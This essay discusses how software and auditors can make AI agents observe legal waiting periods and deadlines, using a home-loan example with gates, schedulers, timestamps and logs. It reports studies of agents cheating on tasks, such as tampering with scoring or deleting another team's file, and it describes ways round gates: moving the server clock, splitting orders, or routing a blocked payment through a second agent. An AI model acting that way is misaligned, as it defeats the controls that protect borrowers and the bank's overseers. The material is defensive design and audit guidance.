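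On this scheme the home loan rule contains three separate norms. The bank's duty not to pay lasts until the wait ends. The borrower's right to cancel is a permission that expires. The bank's duty to refund her within twenty days requires a single act, and it surely continues if the bank is late. The duty to answer the records request also continues after its deadline, so an agent that closed the file on the twenty-first working day would make the breach worse. The warning that an employer owes a job applicant before rejecting her is more like the wedding cake, because it is of little use once someone else has the job.

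Their logic is also "defeasible", which means that one rule can override another. If a borrower validly waives the waiting period and the bank pays at once, the waiver overrides the general ban on paying early, and the software records an exception. Without an order of priority among the rules, the software would record every lawful waiver as a violation.

A later notation, presented in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021), adds an operator for "reparation", the duty that arises from a breach, such as an employer's duty to pay workers for missing days of notice. In *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events, to verify properties of rule systems with deadlines and reparation duties. Such a check could find conflicts before an agent encounters them, for example between two countries'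 rules on deleting files.

There is still little evidence that such schemes fit real law. A companion paper, *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, validated the classification against a single rental contract. But a company can benefit from the four questions without adopting the logic, by answering them in the "after a breach" entry of an ordinary specification.

### Rules without a number

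"A reasonable time" and "without undue delay" have no fixed length, so it helps to check first whether the law offers a substitute. Under the home loan commentary, for example, a bank can collect the co-owners' statements instead of deciding how long to wait for the post.

Some rules pair a vague standard with an outer limit. For example, the EU requires companies to report a data breach without undue delay and within 72 hours. The 72 hours can go into the code, but only as the latest acceptable time. A company that had all the facts by the third hour but reported in the seventy-first would meet the 72-hour limit but probably breach the duty to report without undue delay. Its agent should alert a person as soon as it has enough information for a report, and the company should set a much earlier target for its own staff.

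If the law gives no number, the company has to choose one, such as the five business days that many employers give a job applicant to answer a background report. The code should label that number as company policy and record who chose it, why, and when to review it. Otherwise a later programmer may mistake it for law and build other rules on it.

The rule also needs to allow exceptions to the chosen number. If the applicant replies on the fourth day that she is in hospital and can't get the court papers until next week, five days is no longer reasonable, even if the program counts them correctly. So the program should be able to return "ask a person" as well as "allowed" and "not allowed", and the agent should hold the rejection until somebody has answered.

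## Making an agent wait and making it act on time

An agent can calculate the right date and still pay too early. For the home loan signed on Wednesday 23 December 2026, the borrower can cancel until midnight on Monday the 28th, so the bank's agent must not send her the money before Tuesday the 29th. The bank could write that date into the agent's instructions, but this works only if the agent compares the date with the clock correctly, keeps track of time over six days, and still follows the instructions when a branch manager tells it to hurry.

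### Agents and the clock

Comparing two times is the easiest part, but some models have failed at it. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, Marín (2025) gave eight short scenarios to openly available models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, which was small even for that year. In one scenario, a team has to reach a chemical spill within 20 minutes of an alert that went out 25 minutes ago, and the model must say whether the team can still arrive in time. The deadline had passed in half of the scenarios.

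When the questions were conversational, three models answered every one correctly, but the other two answered yes every time, even when it was too late. Marín then repeated the questions in a more rigid format, and the accuracy of the three models that had been perfect fell to 75%, 62.5% and 37.5%. Training on 200 worked examples improved four of the five models by 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points and made the fifth worse.

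The test has eight scenarios, so a single answer changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points. The rigid format also came with a stricter method of reading the answers, which may explain part of the drop. The paper reports a score of 0% for the two models that always said yes, but always saying yes should earn 50% on a balanced test. Marín concludes that language models need a separate module for checking time limits. The experiment is too small to show that about models in general, and today's leading models are unlikely to make mistakes on arithmetic as simple as 25 minus 20.

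Agents can still lose track of time while they work. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from its context, such as timestamps and tool logs. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and told them to work on each for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time, and could check a clock at any time.

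| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical factor by which a run missed the requested time | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical factor by which the agent misjudged a finished run's length, without time cues | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

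Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to take. On one hard question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from there, and answered after fifteen minutes. In legal terms, it used the wrong trigger event, as a bank's agent would if it counted three business days from when it first opened the file. With a waiting period, this mistake only delays the money, but with a deadline, it could make the bank late.

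Working for an hour is a different task from waiting until Tuesday to pay. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. Sleeping is a poor way to follow an instruction to keep working, but it would be a good way to observe a waiting period. Agents judged elapsed time well when they could see their session's timestamps, and much worse when the researchers removed them. This matters more for waiting periods, because a loan with a six-day wait will probably involve several sessions, and a later one may start without the earlier record.

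Giving the agent the time does not fully solve this. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studied whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look it up again. In one version, the surrounding system stated how many minutes had passed. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's summary of the results, agents kept failing even with timestamps. *ChronoState* (2026) explores feeding trusted elapsed time to the model through a channel outside the prompt. This would give the model a reliable clock, but it would still leave the model to decide whether to pay.

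To meet a deadline, an agent also has to estimate how long the work will take. The agents in the AgentTime study were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, usually by overestimating. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found estimates five to ten times too long in its tests of agent tasks. An agent that overestimates will start early, which is the safer mistake. But about a third of Astra's and Fable's forecasts were not too high, and an agent may also fail to start. In the smart-home tasks in *Words to World* (2026), some agents never set up the future actions the task required.

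### Agents that ignore limits

An agent may know exactly what time it is and still pay when it shouldn't. The security company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose as cheating. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

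The rate varies greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates show that the choice of model matters a great deal and that even the best model sometimes ignores a limit. They don't measure how often an agent would pay loans early, and an agent might do better or worse with a clear legal date. If a bank made 20,000 such loans a year and its agent paid 0.8% early, 160 borrowers would get their money too soon. Firmer instructions help only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that they reduced cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to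 8.5% across 22 models.

The bank therefore needs a component outside the model that prevents the payment. Computer scientists have long studied what such a component can and can't enforce.

### Why blocking works for waits and fails for deadlines

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if a violation happens at an identifiable step and no later step can repair it. Computer scientists call rules of this type safety properties. An example is "The bank does not pay before Tuesday", because the first early payment breaks the rule permanently. The monitor cannot enforce "The agency answers every request eventually", because an agency that has been silent for ten years could still answer tomorrow.

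A deadline with a date also seems to pass this test. If an agency has not answered a records request by midnight on the twentieth working day, it has broken the rule at an identifiable moment and can't undo that. But a monitor can't stop the step that breaks the rule, because that step is the arrival of midnight.

David Basin and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, published in 2013. They separated events that a monitor can control from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Roughly, their condition for enforcing a rule by blocking is:

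`if history h is lawful and the monitor can only observe event u, then h followed by u is lawful`

For the home loan, let *h* be a signed loan with no payment yet, and let *u* be another minute passing. The history is still lawful after *u*, and it stays lawful as long as the monitor blocks the payment. For the records request, let *h* be an unanswered request at 11:59 p.m. on the last day. One more minute makes the history unlawful, and the monitor can't prevent that by blocking an action.

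The monitor could have acted earlier and blocked the request itself, since an office can't be late in answering a request it never received. But software that turned requests away whenever the staff were busy would defeat the purpose of the law while still satisfying the formula. The specification should therefore let the monitor observe the arrival of a request but not prevent it.

The same condition shows when a monitor can't enforce a waiting period. If the branch manager can send the money from another terminal, the monitor can at most observe that payment. To enforce the wait, it has to control every route by which money reaches the borrower, including routes that do not look like loan payments. Otherwise, an agent that can't use the loan payment tool might send the same amount as a "refund".

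Enforcing a deadline requires a component that can act on its own. In 2022, Hublet, Basin and Krstić published a method that lets an enforcer cause some events and suppress others. They write the rules in a temporal logic that can refer to individual people, records and lengths of time. In 2024, Hublet, Lima and colleagues extended the method so that the enforcer can act when time passes, even if the system it watches does nothing. They tested it on rules drawn from European data protection law.

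Software can enforce a deadline if it can perform the required act before time runs out. It can return a fee, because the bank knows the amount and the account, but it usually can't decide whether to release government records. In *CREW v. FEC*, the court held that to meet its deadline, an agency must gather and review the records and tell the requester which ones it will release or withhold, and why. Promising to produce documents later is not enough. A program could refuse every request just before the deadline, but this would help the agency and harm the requesters. When a duty needs judgement, the program should make sure that a person takes up the request in time.

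### Agent-C

Agent-C shows how well blocking works with current agents. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed it to check each tool call, meaning each request by the model to use an outside function, before the call runs. A developer first writes the rules in a small formal language, for example that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening her order. Agent-C then works as follows:

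1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, checks whether the agent could still comply after this call.
5. If it could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another one.

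After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error and the forbidden call does not run. With open models, it can discard just the faulty part of a call, but with models accessed through a company's API, it has to start the request over.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Some customers made ordinary requests, and others tried to make the agent break the policy. The table gives the share of tasks in which the models complied with the policy when it was only in their instructions.

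| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 115 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Shop, adversarial | 17 | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, adversarial | 17 | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All tasks | 199 | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, both models complied in every task and completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks within the policy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% at the airline. So blocking does not have to make an agent less useful, at least if the agent can try again to find a lawful way to do the job.

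A second AI model is a much weaker guard than Agent-C. In the shop, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with the policy in 38% of ordinary tasks with no guard, 77% when another model checked its actions, and 100% with Agent-C. The checking model also blocked so many calls that the agent completed only 10% of the tasks within the policy, compared with 26% with no guard.

The perfect score means the agents followed the rules as the developers wrote them. If a developer counted Christmas Day as a business day, Agent-C would enforce the wrong date just as reliably. The guarantee also holds only if nothing else changes the stored facts between the check and the action. A bank can't rely on that, because a clerk may record a cancellation at the moment the agent asks to pay.

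Agent-C enforces the order of actions but does not measure elapsed time. Its record stores each call with its inputs and outputs but no timestamp, and "time" in its formulas means a position in that record. It can require a signature before a payment, but its record can't show whether three minutes or three days passed between them. The airline's policy used in the test lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, but it fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so the test does not show how an agent behaves as a real period runs out.

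A developer could add a waiting period by having Agent-C check the bank's calendar program to see whether the wait has ended, much as it checks who owns an order. A deadline is harder to enforce. Developers can use Agent-C's language to require one call after another, such as closing a file after opening it. But if the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the session with an error instead of closing the file itself.

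### A gate for the home loan

A bank can combine these ideas in a gate, a component outside the AI model that blocks an action until its conditions are met. The loan signed on 23 December would pass through it like this:

1. The agent prepares the file and requests the payment. It has no password or key for the payment system, so it can do no more than ask.
2. The calendar program takes the signing and delivery dates from the bank's records. It does not rely on dates in the agent's message. It calculates that the payment may go out from 00:00 on Tuesday 29 December.
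3. A separate service issues a dated credential, a digitally signed permission to pay one amount to one account for one loan, which is not valid before that time.
4. On the 29th, the agent presents the credential. The gate checks the signature, the time, the amount and the account, and confirms that nobody has used the credential before.
5. The gate locks the loan record, checks that every owner has confirmed in writing that she has not cancelled, checks that no cancellation has arrived, and pays.

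If the agent asks too early, the gate should return the date when the agent can try again. Otherwise the agent may retry every few seconds for six days.

The lock in the last step prevents a problem that Agent-C assumes will not occur. Without the lock, the gate could check for a cancellation at 9:00:00 and find none, a clerk could enter one at 9:00:01, and the money could still be sent at 9:00:02.

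Software for dated credentials already exists. JSON Web Tokens, a common format for digital permissions on the internet, have an optional "not before" field that sets when a token becomes valid. But the standard lets the receiving program accept a token a few minutes early, in case the two computers' clocks differ. This is sensible for logging in to a website, but at a bank it could release the money at 11:57 p.m. on Monday, while the borrower can still cancel. The programmer should either allow no leeway on the "not before" time or set it a few minutes later.

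The credential must also specify a time zone. If the borrower lives in Hawaii and the bank's computers are in New York, her midnight is 5 a.m. at the bank. The cautious choice is to wait until midnight has passed in both places.

The other checks are still necessary when a credential's date is valid, because the facts may change after the service issues the credential. For example, the wait runs longer if the bank finds that the borrower's husband, as co-owner, got his notice late. The gate should recalculate the date before it pays, and reject the credential if its date is earlier than the new one.

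A small bank with a single payment system could do without the credential, because the gate can calculate the date itself. The credential becomes useful when somebody outside the bank makes the payment, such as an escrow company that can't see the loan file. The company can verify the bank's signature and the date without access to the borrower's private papers. A blockchain can enforce a similar "not before" date through a time lock, without a company in the middle.

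In an emergency, the employee who judges the borrower's statement should approve the waiver with a personal key that the agent can't use. That employee should not be a branch manager with a sales target.

### A scheduler for duties

The gate does not make the bank meet its own deadlines. Suppose the borrower posts a cancellation on Monday 28 December and it reaches the bank on Thursday the 31st. The bank must return any money she has paid and begin releasing its claim on her house by Wednesday 20 January 2027.

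For this, the bank needs a scheduler, a program that stores each duty with its due date and acts when the date approaches. When the mailroom records the letter, the duty should be added to the scheduler automatically. Otherwise, the bank would depend on the agent to notice the letter, understand it and remember to set a reminder. In *Words to World*, some agents left out that kind of setup.

The scheduler might work through these dates:

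- **Monday 4 January:** it asks the agent for the refund amount and a draft of the document that releases the claim.
- **Monday 11 January:** if either is missing, it alerts a named employee.
- **Friday 15 January:** it pays the refund itself if the amount is settled, and otherwise alerts the employee's manager.
- **Wednesday 20 January:** the legal deadline.

The five days between the automatic payment and the deadline include a weekend and a federal holiday on Monday the 18th, so the bank has only two working days to try again if the transfer fails.

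The scheduler's own payment should also go through the gate, because a program that can send money unchecked would be an obvious way around the waiting period. For the refund, the gate would check that the cancellation is real, that the amount matches what the borrower paid, and that she has not already been refunded.

If the gate stops working, no money goes out, so the waiting period stays intact and borrowers soon call to ask where their money is. A scheduler failure is harder to notice, and the bank may not discover it until it has missed a deadline. The scheduler should therefore send an hourly signal to a separate system that alerts somebody if the signal stops. It should also keep its list on disk so that a restart does not erase it.

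### What to do when the clock is wrong

Both components depend on a clock, and clocks can drift or fail. It is safer to treat the time as a range. If the clock might be wrong by ten minutes in either direction, a reading of 00:05 means that the true time is somewhere between 23:55 and 00:15. The rules are then:

`open the gate only if the earliest possible time ≥ the release time`

`perform the duty once the latest possible time ≥ the due time − the safety margin`

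In this example, compared with using a perfect clock, the gate opens ten minutes later, when the clock reads 00:10, and the scheduler acts ten minutes earlier. These differences are trivial for legal periods of several days.

If the clock fails completely, the gate should stay shut, and the scheduler should alert a person who can check the date. An automatic refund of a settled amount could go out at once, since paying it early harms nobody. But the bank would not want the scheduler to perform every duty immediately, because some might have their own waiting periods.

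If the gate fails for a long time, the bank could miss the date by which it promised to pay the borrower. Someone should then have the authority to open the gate for a single loan, after checking the time against two independent sources and confirming that nobody has cancelled the loan.

The agent must not be able to change the clock. An agent with administrator rights on the bank's server could open a gate that uses the server's clock by moving the date forward a week. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this problem in their experiment by running the timer outside the agent's environment. The agent could look up the time but not alter the recorded length of the run. A gate can also compare several time servers and treat any sudden jump as a failure.

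The release time should also be stored as a date, such as 29 December, because a countdown of 134 hours may stop or start over when somebody restarts the computer.

### Who should run the gate

The agent's provider, its principal or the other party to the transaction could run a gate. An outsider such as an escrow company or a public registry could also run one for some rules. The choice affects which acts the gate covers and who might be tempted to open it.

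| Gate run by | Acts it can block | Dates it can check | Who could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Acts by its own agent | Those that the principal supplies | The principal, by changing provider or paying by hand |
| Principal | Acts by staff and software that pass through its systems | Those in its own files | Managers with control over the systems |
| Counterparty or outsider | Acts that need its cooperation | Those it witnessed or can verify | The principal, if it can act without that cooperation |

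A provider can protect many customers with one piece of software, including small firms that could not build a gate themselves. The provider could run Agent-C for them. But it sees only what its agent does and what the customer tells it. If the bank gives the wrong delivery date for the husband's notice, the provider is unlikely to discover the mistake. The provider also loses business if customers dislike being refused.

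The principal is usually in the best position to calculate the wait. The bank has the loan file and controls the payment system, so one gate can cover the agent, the branch manager and any future agent from another provider. Covering future agents matters because timing can change with the model. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's surrounding software, most of the difference in timing followed the model. Without a gate, a bank that switches models might learn that the new one acts too early only when borrowers complain.

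The weakness is that the bank would control a gate that also has to restrain the bank itself. It can reduce this problem by giving control of the gate to a department without sales targets and requiring two people to approve any rule change. These measures help against an impatient manager, but not much against directors who want to pay early.

Someone outside the bank can provide a stronger check. Federal law lets the lender pay the money into escrow during the wait, so an escrow company could run the gate. It would receive the money on the 23rd and release it on the 29th. The company earns its fee either way, although it may still want to please a bank that sends it thousands of loans. The fee is probably too high for a bank that already has a reliable gate.

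The dealer already enforces handgun waiting periods. A buyer's agent can place the order in a second, but the dealer keeps the gun until the period ends. In debt collection, the debtor's phone service could block a collector's eighth call in seven days. This would work whichever agent the collector used, but the service would have to recognise which debt each call concerned, and collectors can have lawful reasons for an extra call.

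If a merger takes legal effect only when a public office registers it, that office could serve as the gate by refusing registration until the antitrust authorities confirm that the waiting period has ended. But the office couldn't stop a purchasing agent from combining the two companies' orders in the second week of that period, because that doesn't require registration. The companies would still need their own gates on shared prices, orders and customer data.

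An employer can lay people off without an outsider's cooperation, so it has to enforce the waiting period itself, in the systems that end people's pay and access. The workers' protection then depends on the employer's own controls and on the money it would owe for breaking the rule.

Deadlines leave less choice about where to put the scheduler. It has to be with the party that owes the duty, because only the bank can refund its borrower from its own account, and only the agency can decide which records to release. The other party can track the deadline too. If the borrower's agent also recorded 20 January, it could remind the bank a week before and tell the borrower on the 21st if the money had not arrived.

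## Proving that the wait took place

In 2028, a borrower's husband tells the bank that he never received notice of his right to cancel their home loan. The couple signed on Wednesday 23 December 2026, and the bank's log shows a payment just after midnight on Tuesday the 29th. If he is telling the truth, the couple can still cancel, because the right can last up to three years when a co-owner gets no notice. The bank's gate, which blocks payments until the wait is over, may have worked, but two years later an auditor has to rely on records, most of which the bank's own software wrote.

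| What she must establish | Evidence | How somebody could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| When the trigger event happened | Signed loan papers and a delivery record for each notice | Write the notice later and put an earlier date on it |
| That the payment came late enough | The bank's payment log and the receiving bank's record | Move the server's clock or edit the log |
| That no earlier act had the same effect | Every payment to the borrower from any of the bank's accounts | Pay through another agent or call the payment something else |
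| Who was told | A receipt from the person's mail server, or her own reply | Write to a mailbox nobody reads, or have software reply |

The hardest thing to prove is that nothing happened earlier, because a list of payments can't show that there were no others. The record kept by the borrower's bank, which received the money, deserves more weight than the lending bank's log. The lending bank benefits if its log shows a payment on the 29th, while the borrower's bank has no stake in the date.

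### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by an independent service that a record existed at a given time. The usual format is RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. Getting a timestamp for the husband's notice takes four steps:

1. The bank's software computes a hash of the notice, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single comma.
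2. It sends the hash, but not the notice, to the timestamping service.
3. The service adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
4. The software checks the signature and the hash, then files the token with the notice.

The service never receives the notice, so it can't confirm what the notice says or whether anybody sent it. The standard also forbids the service from naming the requester in the token. A valid token for 23 December therefore proves that the notice existed by that date, but not that it reached the husband.

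Timestamps are less helpful for the payment because the concern is that it was made too early, rather than too late as with a notice. The bank could pay on the 24th and have the record stamped on the 29th. Proving that a record is no older than a certain time requires including something in it that nobody could have known before then. For example, if an outside service publishes a new random number every midnight, a statement that includes the number for the 29th can't date from the 24th.

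Tokens give the time in UTC, so the auditor has to convert it to the borrower's local time. They can also include a margin of error. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, a cancellation and a payment stamped a second apart could have come in either order, unless the service guarantees that its tokens reflect the true order.

Anyone who steals the service's signing key can issue backdated tokens, so after a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest that the service keep a record of every token it issues, or that the customer get tokens from two services.

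Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, courts in the EU presume that a "qualified" electronic timestamp shows the right date and time and that nobody has changed the data since. Anyone who disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. A court can't reject other electronic timestamps merely because they are unqualified, but they carry no such presumption. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists standards that a qualified service can follow to show that it complies with eIDAS. They include keeping the signing key in a certified device and testing the service's defences every year.

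The presumption covers the date and the data's integrity, not their truth. A false delivery record with a qualified timestamp is still false.

Sorge and Leicht (2022) argue that blockchains can provide at least similar functions, because they preserve both the data and the order in which it was stored. But a bank that can get a qualified timestamp in seconds has little reason to use a blockchain instead.

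### Append-only logs

A bank could timestamp every record honestly and then delete the inconvenient ones. An append-only log exposes this, because each entry includes a hash of the one before. If somebody deletes or changes entry 40, the hash in entry 41 no longer matches.

The bank could still rewrite everything from entry 40 onward, so it needs to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. A working draft on records for legal AI, posted by the internet standards body IETF, calls this an "external anchor". The anchor can be an RFC 3161 timestamp or an entry in a public log. If the bank anchors its log once a day, its staff have up to a day to rewrite it, so anchoring every hour is better.

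One hash can cover a whole day's entries. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single "root" hash remains. With 5,000 entries, an auditor needs at most 13 other hashes to check that an entry belongs to the root. The public log holds only hashes, so the loan stays private. If an entry is short enough to guess, such as "paid 29 December", the software should add random characters before hashing it, or an outsider could try every date until one matches.

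The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* sets a standard for such logs and compares registering a signed statement with having a document notarised. A log's operator could cheat by showing the bank one version and the auditor another. An earlier draft, *SCITT Architecture* (2024), calls this equivocation. The auditor can detect it by comparing the root hash she receives with someone else's.

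A log covers only the systems that write to it. If a manager pays from a terminal that isn't connected, the log will omit the payment and every hash will still match. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with the bank's accounts, where the payment must appear. She should also look at requests that the gate refused, because a refusal gives somebody a reason to try to bypass the gate.

### Agent identifiers

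If twelve agents share one password, a log entry that reads "loan agent" doesn't show which one acted. Each agent needs its own identifier, linked to a signing key that no other agent uses. The bank should also keep a register of which principal, provider and model version belonged to each identifier, and when. Without the dates, the auditor can't tell whether the agent that paid in December is the one she can test today.

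A signature shows only which key somebody used. The Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, part of a draft standard for agents' purchases, warns that anyone who steals an agent's key can make commitments in the principal's name. It recommends keeping keys in hardware or issuing short-lived keys for a limited purpose.

People who approve an agent's actions need identifiers too. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a company's draft proposal, describes a receipt in which an approver signs one exact action before it happens. The receipt identifies the agent that proposed the action, the approver and the version of the policy that required approval. The agent can't approve its own proposal, and the system that carries out the action must reject a receipt it has already used. In the draft's example, an approval expires after fifteen minutes.

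The receipt does not prove that the approver understood the action. It also relies on a separate directory to link the approver's key to a real person, so whoever controls the directory could invent an approver.

### Delay by computation

Timestamps and logs require trust in whoever runs them. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a mathematical way to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. In one of their examples, a homeowner gives her lender a series of encrypted mortgage payments, and one becomes usable each month.

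The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. She then picks a starting number a and hides the key to the message with

`b = a^(2^t) mod n`

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anybody who doesn't know p and q has to square a, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. At a million squarings a second, a three-day puzzle needs a t of about 259 billion.

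The creator can take a shortcut. As a small example, let p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. Repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately computes 2⁴ = 16.

The delay in a time-lock puzzle passes only while somebody is computing. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle for five years, it opens after about fifteen. Faster hardware also opens it sooner. In the 1990s Rivest set a puzzle, LCS35, meant to last about 35 years. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he congratulated the people who had just solved it. When exact timing matters, Rivest and colleagues recommend having trusted third parties release a key on the right date. They suggest splitting the key among several parties so that no single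 one can release it early.

The creator of a time-lock puzzle can check the answer quickly, but others generally have to repeat the work. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines a function whose output anyone can verify quickly. The function takes a set number of sequential steps to compute and has only one valid output for each input.

A bank could feed the hash of the husband's notice into such a function on the 23rd and attach the result to the payment. A regulator could then confirm that a long sequential computation took place after the notice was written. But with hardware ten times faster than the regulator assumed, the bank could finish a three-day computation in 7.2 hours. Boneh and colleagues call this use "fragile" for that reason. The method is better suited to lotteries, where a long computation stops a participant from working out the result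 in time to manipulate it.

The function also counts computing steps rather than business days, and the bank can start it before the husband receives anything. Even a perfect result proves only that a machine ran the computation. It can't show that anyone reconsidered, because the couple could have left the notice unopened for all three days.

### Recording what an agent accepted

A shopper's approval is often much less specific than her agent's purchase. *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, a September 2026 report by the payments news site PYMNTS, gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. She has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

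The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June by the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger, records the terms of such purchases. According to the protocol's document *The Standard*, a seller only has to publish a link to its terms as a file that agents can download. The seller may add a hash of that file and require the buyer's agent to sign it. If the seller later changes its cancellation terms, the hash shows which version applied to the sale.

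The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes the protocol as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. Pauses for approval come from a separate set of instructions on the buyer's side, the protocol's *Buyer Policy*, which recommends involving a human when, for instance, a purchase exceeds a certain amount or the seller is new. PYMNTS reported that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but this part of the policy is only advisory. The policy also lets a "supervisor agent" give the approval, so an auditor who finds an approval still has to check whether it came from a person.

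The record can mislead even when a person did approve, because the agent might show her a summary and then sign a different document. The Legal Context Protocol therefore requires the text she sees to match the signed text exactly. Its *Legal Significance* acknowledges that a signature does not settle whether the agent had authority to make the purchase.

Banks have a similar problem with payments. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what its principal authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion of how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, held at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a strong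 reason to keep a record of the instructions. Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, complains that US payment-dispute rules give no clear framework for such cases and that audit rules don't explain how to evaluate agents' logs as evidence of a company's controls.

One option is to send the authorisation with the payment. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, King Yew C proposes a mandate that software can check before acting. The mandate would contain spending caps, the permitted tasks and counterparties, an expiry date, the agent's identity, and the amount above which a person must approve again. For a waiting period, it would also need a start date.

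### Complying in form only

A bank that wants to pay early can write a notice on the 28th and date it the 23rd. An auditor would see that the first outside timestamp is later than the date on the notice. She might also find that the notice uses a template the bank adopted on the 26th. A missing timestamp could mean that the service was down, but then every loan from that hour should lack one. If only the loans paid out fastest lack timestamps, backdating is the more likely explanation.

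A subtler version uses genuine timestamps. The bank's agent prepares several notices with different terms on the 23rd, has them all stamped, and later produces whichever one helps the bank. The timestamps don't name the requester, so an auditor can discover that one loan had several stamped notices only if the bank had to log every timestamp request.

Splitting a transaction can evade a rule that applies only above a minimum size. One sample policy for the Legal Context Protocol requires human approval above $10,000, so an agent could buy $27,000 of equipment without approval by placing three orders of $9,000. The auditor would see orders to the same seller, close together and just under the limit. A cumulative cap, like the one in King Yew C's mandate, would stop the second order if the cap's period included both orders. The US layoff statute also guards against splitting. If an employer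 closes a plant by dismissing 30 workers in March and 30 in April, the statute generally adds the groups together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes, so the auditor should total the dismissals over 90 days.

After the gate blocks the loan agent, an agent in the credit card department could still send the borrower the same amount. The loan agent's log would show nothing wrong, so the auditor should search for the borrower's name and the amount across every agent in the bank's register. Suspicious signs include a matching payment soon after a refusal, a message between the two agents, and a second agent that had never dealt with the borrower before.

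Approval in advance is harder to judge because some of it is harmless. The bank may schedule a payment on the 23rd for the 29th, since the wait isn't meant to make the bank reconsider. But it can't rely on a borrower's statement that she has not cancelled if she signed it on the 23rd and dated it the 29th. An auditor might notice that dozens of customers appear to have signed within seconds of midnight, or that nobody opened the document that night. A timestamp from the 29th would not reveal the early signing, because it can't show that the signature is new. The bank should have each customer include in the signed statement a random code that an outside service publishes only after the period ends.

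### An audit of one loan

This log for the couple's loan is invented. They live in New York, five hours behind UTC, so the gate could open at 05:00 UTC on 29 December.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Who | What happened | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 Dec, 15:02 | Borrower and husband | Sign the loan | Timestamp, 15:03 |
| 2 | 23 Dec, 15:05 | Loan agent | Emails the loan papers and notices to both | Receipt from the borrower's mail server only |
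| 3 | 24 Dec, 14:10 | Loan agent | Asks to pay $40,000; the gate refuses | Hourly hash of the log |
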